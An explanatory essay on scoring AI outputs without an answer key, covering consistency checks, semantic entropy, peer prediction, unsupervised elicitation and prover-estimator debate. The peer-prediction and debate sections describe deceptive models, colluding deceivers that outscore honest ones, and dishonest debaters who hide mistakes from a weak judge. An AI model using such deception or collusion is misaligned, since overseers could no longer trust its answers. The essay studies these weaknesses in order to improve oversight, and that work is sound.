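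When a court jails suspects before trial, it can't observe whether they would have committed another crime if released. Suppose a court hears 1,000 cases, jails the 400 suspects whom a model rates as most dangerous and releases the other 600, of whom 60 commit another crime before trial. Had the court released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 6%, if none of the jailed suspects would have committed another crime, to 46%, if all of them would have. The model might have been wrong about most of the people in jail, and the court's records wouldn't show it. The model's accuracy on the released suspects can't settle the question, because the court released them for their lower risk ratings.

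If a courthouse assigns cases at random, strict and lenient judges see similar suspects. Researchers can then estimate how often the extra suspects whom lenient judges release commit crimes. The estimate is an average for borderline cases and gives no information about suspects whom every judge would jail.

Policy forecasts face the same difficulty, because only forecasts for the policy that is chosen can be checked against an outcome. For example, a city council may want to know what will happen to crime if it cuts the police budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that traders on a prediction market can bet on such a conditional question and get their money back if the council doesn't make the cut. AI systems can answer these questions cheaply, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before that article, they did significantly worse than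 on ordinary questions. The institute is working on a new test.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead the council. Cities may cut police budgets because their economies are failing, and a failing economy may itself raise crime. A forecaster could then correctly predict more crime in cities that make cuts, even if the cuts cause little of it. In a field experiment, the city would choose at random which districts get fewer patrols, so the economy couldn't influence the choice. With enough districts, a clear difference in crime would probably be due to the patrols, but the city would learn only the average effect of reducing them.

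## Consistency: finding errors without knowing the answer

Suppose a forecaster tells the city council that there is a 30% chance it will cut the police budget, a 40% chance that crime will rise if it does, and a 20% chance that both will happen. The council can tell that at least one of these forecasts is wrong without waiting to see what happens, because the first two imply a 12% chance of both (0.3 × 0.4).

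This is a consistency check, a test of whether several answers by one model could all be true together. Fluri and colleagues give the general form. Write f(x) for the model's answer to question x. If the questions stand in some relation P, their true answers must stand in some relation Q, so a model that answers every question correctly satisfies

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

In the council's case, P holds because the questions ask about the cut, about crime given the cut, and about both together. Q is the rule that the third probability equals the product of the first two. If the answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

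The standard is external because 0.3 × 0.4 is 0.12 whatever criminologists believe about policing. The check is complete, because correct forecasts always pass, but it isn't sound, because wrong forecasts can pass too. Forecasts of 60%, 50% and 30% would pass because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, but all three could be badly wrong.

### Chess positions that must be worth the same

A beginner can see that some pairs of chess positions must have the same value, even when no grandmaster could reliably grade Leela Chess Zero's evaluation of either one. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues compared its ratings before and after four changes that shouldn't affect them: swapping White's and Black's set-ups, turning or reflecting a board without pawns, playing the only legal move, and playing the move that Leela itself recommends.

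| Change | Positions | Ratings differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Small differences in evaluation after a recommended move are normal, since the game is then one move nearer its end. Turning or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.5, a quarter of the whole scale, in about 1 in 1,100 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate was 0%, because the move let White force mate.

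Searching eight times as many continuations reduced Leela's failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Random sampling also missed many of the worst cases. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to increase the disagreement, found up to nine times as many large failures. A low failure rate on ordinary positions is therefore weak evidence of how the engine will do against someone looking for its mistakes.

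### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long superseded, on questions about the future. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2:

| Rule | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
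| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals never go backwards | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A), since both products are the chance that A and B both happen. GPT-4's 58.8% here isn't directly comparable with its much better results on the other checks, because the scores use different scales. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of 4 percentage points gives a score of 0.2. The probabilities of an event and its opposite have to add up to 20 points more or less than 100% to get the same score.

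The bail test used the records of 1,560 real suspects and ten altered versions of each, some better and some worse. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. It is hard to justify both decisions, whatever the suspect would have done. But the rule behind this check is less certain than a rule of arithmetic. It assumes that a worse record should never help a suspect, and a statistician could in principle find a group in which people with longer records commit fewer new crimes.

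### Inconsistency as a bettor's profit

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, replaced these separate scales with one unit, the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. They used ten checks. With F(A) for the forecast of event A, three of them are:

- negation: F(A) + F(not A) = 1;
- conjunction: F(A and B) is no larger than F(A) or F(B), and no smaller than F(A) + F(B) − 1;
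- conditional probability: F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B).

If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, and will trade $1 contracts at those prices, a bettor can sell her both contracts for $1.10 and later pay out $1 whatever happens. At fixed prices he could repeat this for unlimited profit, so Paleka and colleagues imagine a market in which his trades move the prices. If he moves a price from p₀ to p, he earns ln(p/p₀) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't.

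His best plan is to move the prices to 44.9% and 55.1%, which add up to 100%. If the event happens, he loses 10.6 cents on the event's contract and gains 11.7 on its opposite. If it doesn't happen, he gains 9.6 cents and loses 8.6. He ends up about one cent ahead either way, so the inconsistency scores 0.01. In general, for forecasts a and b of an event and its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

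V = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

The sum of 89% and 1% also misses 100% by ten points, but these forecasts score 0.057. The higher score makes sense, because the forecaster gave a 1% chance to something her other answer implies has an 11% chance. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as failing if it scores 0.01 or more.

### Does consistency go with accuracy?

A consistency score is available immediately, so it would be very useful if it predicted how accurate a forecaster will turn out to be. Paleka and colleagues compared the scores with Brier scores. Their forecasters used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate:

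| Inconsistency measured by | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only the conditional probability check had a correlation with Brier scores above 0.9, and only on one set of questions. It was the best of ten checks, each scored in two ways, so the high figure may be partly due to chance. Stronger models also tend to do better across tasks, which could explain part of the correlation. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the ten checks combined.

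Paleka and colleagues then tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini a question and some logically related ones, worked out the prices the bettor would choose, and returned the new price for the original question. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks the program used, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

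*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an older result that moving a set of inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent set always improves their total Brier score (lower is better). Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that an event happens and a 60% chance that it doesn't. The nearest consistent pair is 45% and 55%. If the event happens, the correction lowers the total from 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 to 0.605, and if it doesn't, from 0.41 to 0.405. But the guarantee covers only the total. If the event happens, the score for the first forecast gets worse, rising from 0.25 to about 0.30. Someone who asked only that question may therefore gain nothing from the correction, and the total improves by only 0.005 in this example.

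Training for accuracy doesn't reliably produce consistency either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the outcomes of past events. The model's violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell by 15% overall, but those of the negation rule rose by 46%.

### Newer models

Models from 2026 are still inconsistent, though less obviously. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 related events on the next trading day. In one case, a model assigned 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to either, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who splits a $1 stake equally among three contracts priced at these probabilities can guarantee a profit of a third of the gap,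 or 1.1 cents.

The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have been trained on the stock prices, which could explain part of this correlation, because a model that had memorised every outcome would be both accurate and perfectly consistent.

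Random variation between runs explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. The wording of the prompt mattered more. Inconsistency rose when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%, and nearly vanished when the user asked about all 14 events at once instead of one at a time.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on a harder rule. A model reads, for example, some reports of a claim and the track records of their sources. Separate calls then ask how likely the claim is, how likely it is that a certain source is careful, and how likely the claim is in either case. If the source is careful with probability 70%, and the claim is 90% likely if it is and 50% likely if it isn't, the claim's overall probability must be

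0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from such sums by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had the largest gap, equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50%. Models now almost always pass simple checks, such as whether the probabilities they give for an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

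Potash's questions had known answers, so he could also measure accuracy. Larger inconsistencies correlated with larger errors in every model (0.40 to 0.62). As Potash points out, this is partly automatic, because if two estimates of one quantity are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was inconsistent, its direct answer was usually further off than the sum, while for Haiku the sum was further off on average. Even when the direct answer and the sum nearly matched, the models' direct answers were wrong by the equivalent of 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%.

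### Asking the same question ten times

The simplest consistency check is to repeat a question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and have a language model group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Portugal" and "Fado is the national music of Portugal" count as one answer to a question about fado. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, a simple version of semantic entropy is

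H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

A model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. If six out of ten answers name G12C and four name G12D, the entropy of the answers, H, is 0.67 nats. If all ten agree, H is 0.

Semantic entropy was higher for an incorrect answer than for a correct one about 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of tasks and older models. The figure was 69% for a measure that ignored meaning. Grouping answers by meaning can cause false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method treated these as different answers.

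The method works when a model's answer is more or less arbitrary, because the model will probably give a different one next time. But a model that has learned the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains may repeat it ten times out of ten, and H is then 0, as it would be for a true answer. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't help with errors that a model has learned consistently.

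Models can make confident errors on questions they usually answer correctly, so not all such errors come from a false belief. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that small open models reliably answered correctly and asked them in a new setting, such as a child wanting help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and the models gave 10–40% of these wrong answers with high certainty. Repeatedly sampling one version of the prompt would miss many of those confident errors, but comparing answers across versions would expose them.

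Errors can also become more consistent as a text goes on. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy in four Qwen3 models was 28–34% lower for invented claims that followed another invention than for the first one. A model that has just placed a scientist at the wrong university may then name her department there with little variation between samples, because later details fit the first mistake.

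### From consistency to truth

Someone who questions a model at length and finds no contradiction may conclude that its answers are true. The argument has three premises:

1. True answers never contradict one another.
2. These answers don't contradict one another.
3. If they were false, they would probably have contradicted one another somewhere.

True answers never contradict one another, but they can appear to if the examiner is wrong about how the questions are related. Fluri and colleagues use a pair of questions about whether a banana variety's share of exports will fall below 50%, one worded "by 2035" and the other "before 2035". A reader who takes "by 2035" to include that year could correctly answer them differently.

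Showing that a large set of answers contains no contradiction is harder than finding one. An examiner tests only the rules she has thought of. Dragonevskiy also notes that checking a set of forecasts for full consistency is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large set.

The claim that false answers would probably contradict one another is the weakest. Suppose a burglary suspect says he was in Lyon on the Friday night. He describes the train and the hotel in detail, and no amount of questioning exposes a contradiction. He did take the trip, but a week earlier, and he has moved every date by seven days, so even the days of the week are right. His alibi is false, but his answers are consistent because they come from a real trip.

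Consistent forecasts can still be useless. Someone who answers 50% to everything passes the negation check but fails the conditional probability check, because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who would pass every consistency check because he is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

How much a passed check should raise our confidence depends on how often false accounts pass it. If true accounts always pass, false ones pass with probability f, and the account had a probability t of being true beforehand, then afterwards

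P(true) = t / (t + (1 − t)f).

Suppose an account has a 50% chance of being true. If one in ten false accounts would pass a check, passing it raises that chance to 91%. If nine in ten would pass, the chance rises only to 53%. Two witnesses who can't confer will seldom invent the same false details, so f, the share of false accounts that would pass, is low and their agreement is good evidence. Agreement between separate sessions with one model can be weaker evidence, because a false belief stored in the model can affect every answer in the same way.

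A contradiction therefore proves that something is wrong, but a passed check rules out only errors that would have broken the rules tested. Consistency can still make outside evidence more powerful. The suspect's train, dinner and rain all depend on the date, so a hotel register showing that he checked out a week before the burglary would refute the whole alibi.

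## Scoring answers when no one has the key

When nobody has the correct answer, researchers have tried to score AI outputs in three other ways. They compare an answer with other answers, search inside the model for what it represents as true, or have two models argue before a weaker judge.

### The surprisingly popular answer

The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia, because Philadelphia is a large and historic city in the state. A majority vote gets this question wrong even with thousands of voters. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The method picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

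People who know about Harrisburg usually suspect that most others don't, so they expect to lose the vote. People who say "yes" see no reason why anyone would disagree. Both groups therefore predict a large majority for "yes", and "no" gets more votes than predicted even though it loses.

Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues show this with two idealised questions, the second of which is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The last two rows of the table follow from their numbers:

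| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who say no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have the same votes and confidence and differ only in the predictions, so any rule that uses only votes and confidence must give both the same answer and get one wrong.

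The idealised people in this example know that 95% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67% would if it weren't, but they don't know whether it is. Their predictions are therefore averages of 95% and 67%, weighted by how likely they think each case is. The actual yes vote is 67%, lower than any such average. In general, an answer is more popular when it is true than when it is false, so the true answer gets more votes than people predict. Unlike Condorcet's theorem, this argument doesn't require each voter to be more likely right than wrong.

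Real people know much less about how others would vote. Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, which gave the rule little information. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) builds on the same idea. It reports that its method picks similar answers on the same 490 questions, but gives each a probability and so gets better Brier scores.

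The art prices show a common way for majorities to fail. Everyone knows that few paintings sell for more than $30,000, so most people guess low when they see an unfamiliar one. A professional had about a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals priced it that high only 10% of the time. A majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule corrects for this by accepting the higher price once about 25% of the panel votes for it.

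Prelec and colleagues claim only that the rule finds the best answer given the evidence the panel has, and that answer may be false if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. A voter can also cheat by predicting few votes for her favourite answer, which makes its actual support look surprisingly high. Paying people for accurate predictions discourages this.

Language models have gained little from the rule so far. It was one of the methods that brought no consistent gain in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' polling tests. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) predicts that groups of models will benefit only to the extent that their errors are weakly correlated, and models share many errors. The rule needs some answerers who know that Harrisburg is the capital and realise that the others don't.

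### Peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, also score answers by means of other answers, but nobody has to forecast a vote. Several models answer a question. One of them, the source, is up for scoring, and another is the target. A third model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without help and then after reading the source's answer. The source earns

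score = log Pr(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a 20% chance at first and 60% after reading the source's answer. The source scores ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10. If the source's answer is misleading and lowers the chance to 10%, the source scores ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69. Real answers are several hundred words long, so their probabilities are tiny, but only the ratio matters. Every model takes turns as source and target, and its final score is its average score as a source.

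The expert only has to assign probabilities to text, which every language model can do, and never has to identify the right answer. Qiu and colleagues expect good answers to score well because someone who solves a tricky problem can often tell where others will go wrong, while someone who made a mistake is little help in predicting the correct solution.

They support this with a theorem from earlier work that honesty is an equilibrium. If all the other models answer honestly and the experts report their real probabilities, no model can raise its expected score by answering dishonestly. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The theorem assumes a shared prior, meaning that all the models and experts agree in advance on how likely each combination of honest answers is. For example, they must agree on how likely one model is to say Harrisburg if another does. Qiu and colleagues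 call this assumption unrealistic and prove a weaker version without it. In that version, honesty is nearly the best strategy if there are many models and experts, and their priors come from the same population and don't differ too much.

In these theorems, a model is honest if it reports its own answer, so a model that has learned a myth is honest when it repeats the myth. Another equilibrium can also score as high as honesty. If every model swapped "true" and "false" and the expert expected it, their answers would predict one another just as well.

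In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then had four copies of Llama answer questions, one of them instructed to deceive, and used a model with only 0.135 billion parameters as the expert. Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones restored most of the lost accuracy. The model recovered less when they used an LLM judge instead, even one with 7 billion parameters.

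This is impressive for such a small expert, but the same training barely affected a Llama model that hadn't been taught to deceive. So the experiment shows that peer prediction can undo deliberate damage, but not that it can make an ordinary model more accurate.

### Do weaker experts work better?

Qiu and colleagues also claim that peer prediction resists deception better as the size gap between the answering models and the expert grows. LLM judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. They argue that an expert that can nearly solve the problem gains little from reading someone else's answer, while a weak expert relies on it heavily, so both the benefit of an honest answer and the harm of a deceptive one are large.

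Most of the deceptive models were following an instruction to deceive. But Qiu and colleagues found the same trend with a model from the 2024 study in which training on approval made wrong answers more convincing. They also found it when the answers came from different families of models, so honest answers didn't score higher only because they sounded alike.

Their other results are less favourable. The next table shows how strongly scores correlated with whether an answer was correct, for answering models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

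| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers scored higher on average than correct ones, so a developer who chose the most capable expert available would have rewarded mistakes. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to be low even for a good score, but that doesn't explain the negative correlations.

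A smaller expert wasn't always better at catching deception. When a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote the answers, the honest answer outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert from the same family, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter expert. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by question category, with values of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

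Qiu and colleagues advise developers to test several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keep the best one. This is sensible, but it still requires an answer key, and an expert that does well on mathematics may fail on questions whose answers nobody knows.

### When the answerers share a mistake

Suppose three of four models answer that people use only a tenth of their brains, and the fourth answers that this is a myth. The expert initially assigns a 70% probability to the target's answer, which repeats the myth. Reading another answer that repeats it raises the probability to 90%, and that answer scores ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25. The correct answer lowers the probability to 50% and scores ln(0.5/0.7) = −0.34. The fourth model could score higher by adding that most people believe the myth, because this would make the target's answer easier to predict. But then its score would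 depend on mentioning the mistake as well as avoiding it.

Deceptive models can reinforce one another in the same way. Qiu and colleagues varied how many of four Llama copies had instructions to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

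The theorems consider only the case where one model departs from honesty while the rest stay honest, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. This limitation matters even if models don't conspire. If a developer trains several copies of one model and they all learn the same way to mislead, their answers will help to predict one another.

### Looking for truth inside a model

A model may contain information about whether a claim is true even when its answer is false. For example, it may have learned that a belief is both common and mistaken. Unsupervised elicitation aims to extract what a model represents as true without using human labels.

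Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for this information in the model's activations, the numbers that it computes while it reads. The researcher takes a claim and writes it twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". She then trains a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations for each version into a probability. If p₁ is the probability for the "yes" version and p₂ the one for the "no" version, the training makes this quantity as small as possible:

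(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)².

The first part penalises the probe if the two probabilities don't add up to 1, as in the consistency check for an event and its opposite. The second penalises uncertainty, since giving both versions 50% would otherwise be a perfect solution. A probe that gives 90% and 10% gets a penalty of 0.01, and one that gives 50% and 50% gets 0.25.

The formula has no term for truth, so a probe could also get a low penalty by detecting whether a person mentioned in the prompt would agree with the claim, because that person can't agree with both versions. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Researchers usually try both directions and report the one that better matches the known answers, which they couldn't do if nobody had the answers.

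### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, work with a model's predictions instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. It gives each set of labels the score

U = α × P − I.

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to those labels. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both labelled "true". The researchers choose the weight α. Without the penalty for contradictions, a set in which every label is "true" could get a high score, because each label would be easy to predict.

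There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the existing ones.
3. It repairs any contradictions this creates.
4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely the larger the fall and the longer the search has run.

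It can return to earlier examples and correct them. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels. The table compares this with training on labels that people supplied, and with CCS:

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

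The researchers initially doubted such good results, so they repeated the experiment with a file that contained no labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. The first two tasks have reference answers that don't depend on a vote. The third task's key is the majority view of four people, so the 68.0% measures agreement with human opinion.

Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on a task that models do much better than people, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators averaged 60% accuracy. ICM reached 79.7%, almost the same as the 80.5% from training on the true answers. This is good evidence that a model can hold usable knowledge that its supervisors lack.

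The researchers then used ICM to train a reward model, which they used to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did as well on average as one trained with the company's own human labels, better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models graded the replies, so the comparison shows which replies that model scored higher, not which were true.

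ICM finds only concepts that already stand out to the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, and nobody could have, since the instructions didn't mention the sun. Models also learned more from ICM's labels than from equally accurate labels with random errors, probably because ICM's errors fit the model's own understanding of the task. This suggests a more serious limit, since labels that fit a model's mistaken beliefs would also predict one another well.

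### Three stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test sets are too easy. On a typical set, truth is the most noticeable difference between the examples, about half the claims are true, and every question has an answer. They built sets without these advantages and tested CCS, several other probes and several prompting methods on Llama models. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute. It repeatedly feeds a model's labels back to it as examples, and in earlier work its labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

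In the first test, the model read that a professor favoured a certain answer, chosen at random, and then had to say which of two maths solutions was better. This distraction lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense usually changed it by less than 2.

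The methods failed more badly on political statements. Canavan and colleagues used comments from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, each labeled for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes. A developer without an answer key could easily mistake such a method for a fact-checker, because it would sort the statements consistently and with high confidence.

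The second test used unbalanced data, which is what a security team would normally have because real attacks are rare. The task was to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, after training on a set that was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, no method that learned from it scored above 0.75. A probe trained instead on simple labelled statements about which number is larger scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

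The results were better in mathematics. Compared with training on a balanced set, CCS did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct, but as well or better when every solution was wrong. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising and don't explain it.

The third test mixed maths solutions with political claims about what the law ought to be, such as how it should treat the right to bear arms. The researchers treat these claims as having no objectively correct answer. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and the political claims scores in between. To measure this, they calculated

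relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / Var(all),

where Var is the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread, and "all" is an equal mixture of both kinds. If every political claim gets the same middling score, relative confidence is 100%. If a method scores politics just as decisively as mathematics, it is 50%.

Relative confidence stayed below 60% for every unsupervised method and for the probe trained on easy questions, even though some methods ranked maths solutions well (above 0.8 on the scale from the second test). If the political and mathematical scores have the same average, a figure below 60% means that the political scores spread at least 82% as widely as the mathematical ones. But relative confidence also falls when the two averages differ, as they did for CCS. Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture is unrealistic and that some methods may only have learned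 to tell the two datasets apart.

They also tried combining many probes, and combining unsupervised training with labels for easier questions. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably. They found all these failures by using answers they had withheld from the methods. When nobody has the answers, the same failures could go unnoticed.

### Reducing a long argument to one step

The third approach keeps a judge but makes the judge's task easier. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models debate an answer while a human decides which one wins. The models may have far more knowledge than the judge, but each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

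*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that proposes a large change to a program. A critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model defends the function line by line. The critic then disputes a line that calls a library, a collection of ready-made code. The model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the company runs.

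This can reduce an argument of a million steps to a single step that the judge has to check. The first model labels both halves of the argument correct, and the critic marks one half as containing a mistake. They then divide that half in the same way, and reach a single step after 20 rounds.

Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with little computing power could settle very hard problems this way, but they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. A critic with unlimited computing power always knows which half to choose, whereas a real critic may know that an argument contains a mistake without knowing where.

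### Mistakes that neither side can find

When a very large number is the product of two secret primes, a quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that none of them contains a factor. The critic knows that at least one of these ten claims is false but has to guess which. If it guesses wrong, the debate continues with a true claim and the dishonest debater wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that arguments of this kind arose naturally in earlier experiments on debate.

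One solution is a debate in which the critic can admit that it doesn't know where the mistake is. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that smaller claim, and the judge decides only at the last level. The prover gains if the estimator was wrong in the direction the prover named, and loses if the error was in the other direction.

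In the example, the estimator can represent that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with each equally likely. It gives the original claim a probability of 0% and each of the ten smaller claims 90%. Suppose the debate ends after one round and the prover objects that 90% is too low for some range. Nine times out of ten, the range contains no factor and the prover gains 10 points. One time in ten, it contains the factor and the prover loses 90, so on average the prover gains nothing from the hidden mistake.

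Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always do about this well against a dishonest prover, on average over many questions. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and their bound on how much more includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in a round. With ten smaller claims this factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only when q is very small.

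The method also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose a proof has ten steps, all correct and all necessary. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one step is wrong, reject the conclusion and give each step a 90% chance of being correct. The prover can show only that one of these probabilities was 10 points too low, although the estimator was completely wrong about the conclusion. To rule out such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if changing each smaller answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. A lower ρ is better.

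In the ten-step proof, one randomly chosen error overturns the conclusion, and each step has a 10% chance of containing it, so ρ must be at least 10. An argument that rests on many separate pieces of evidence can be more stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a sceptic has to discredit a quarter of those to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels. With five levels, that means about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when it is 10.

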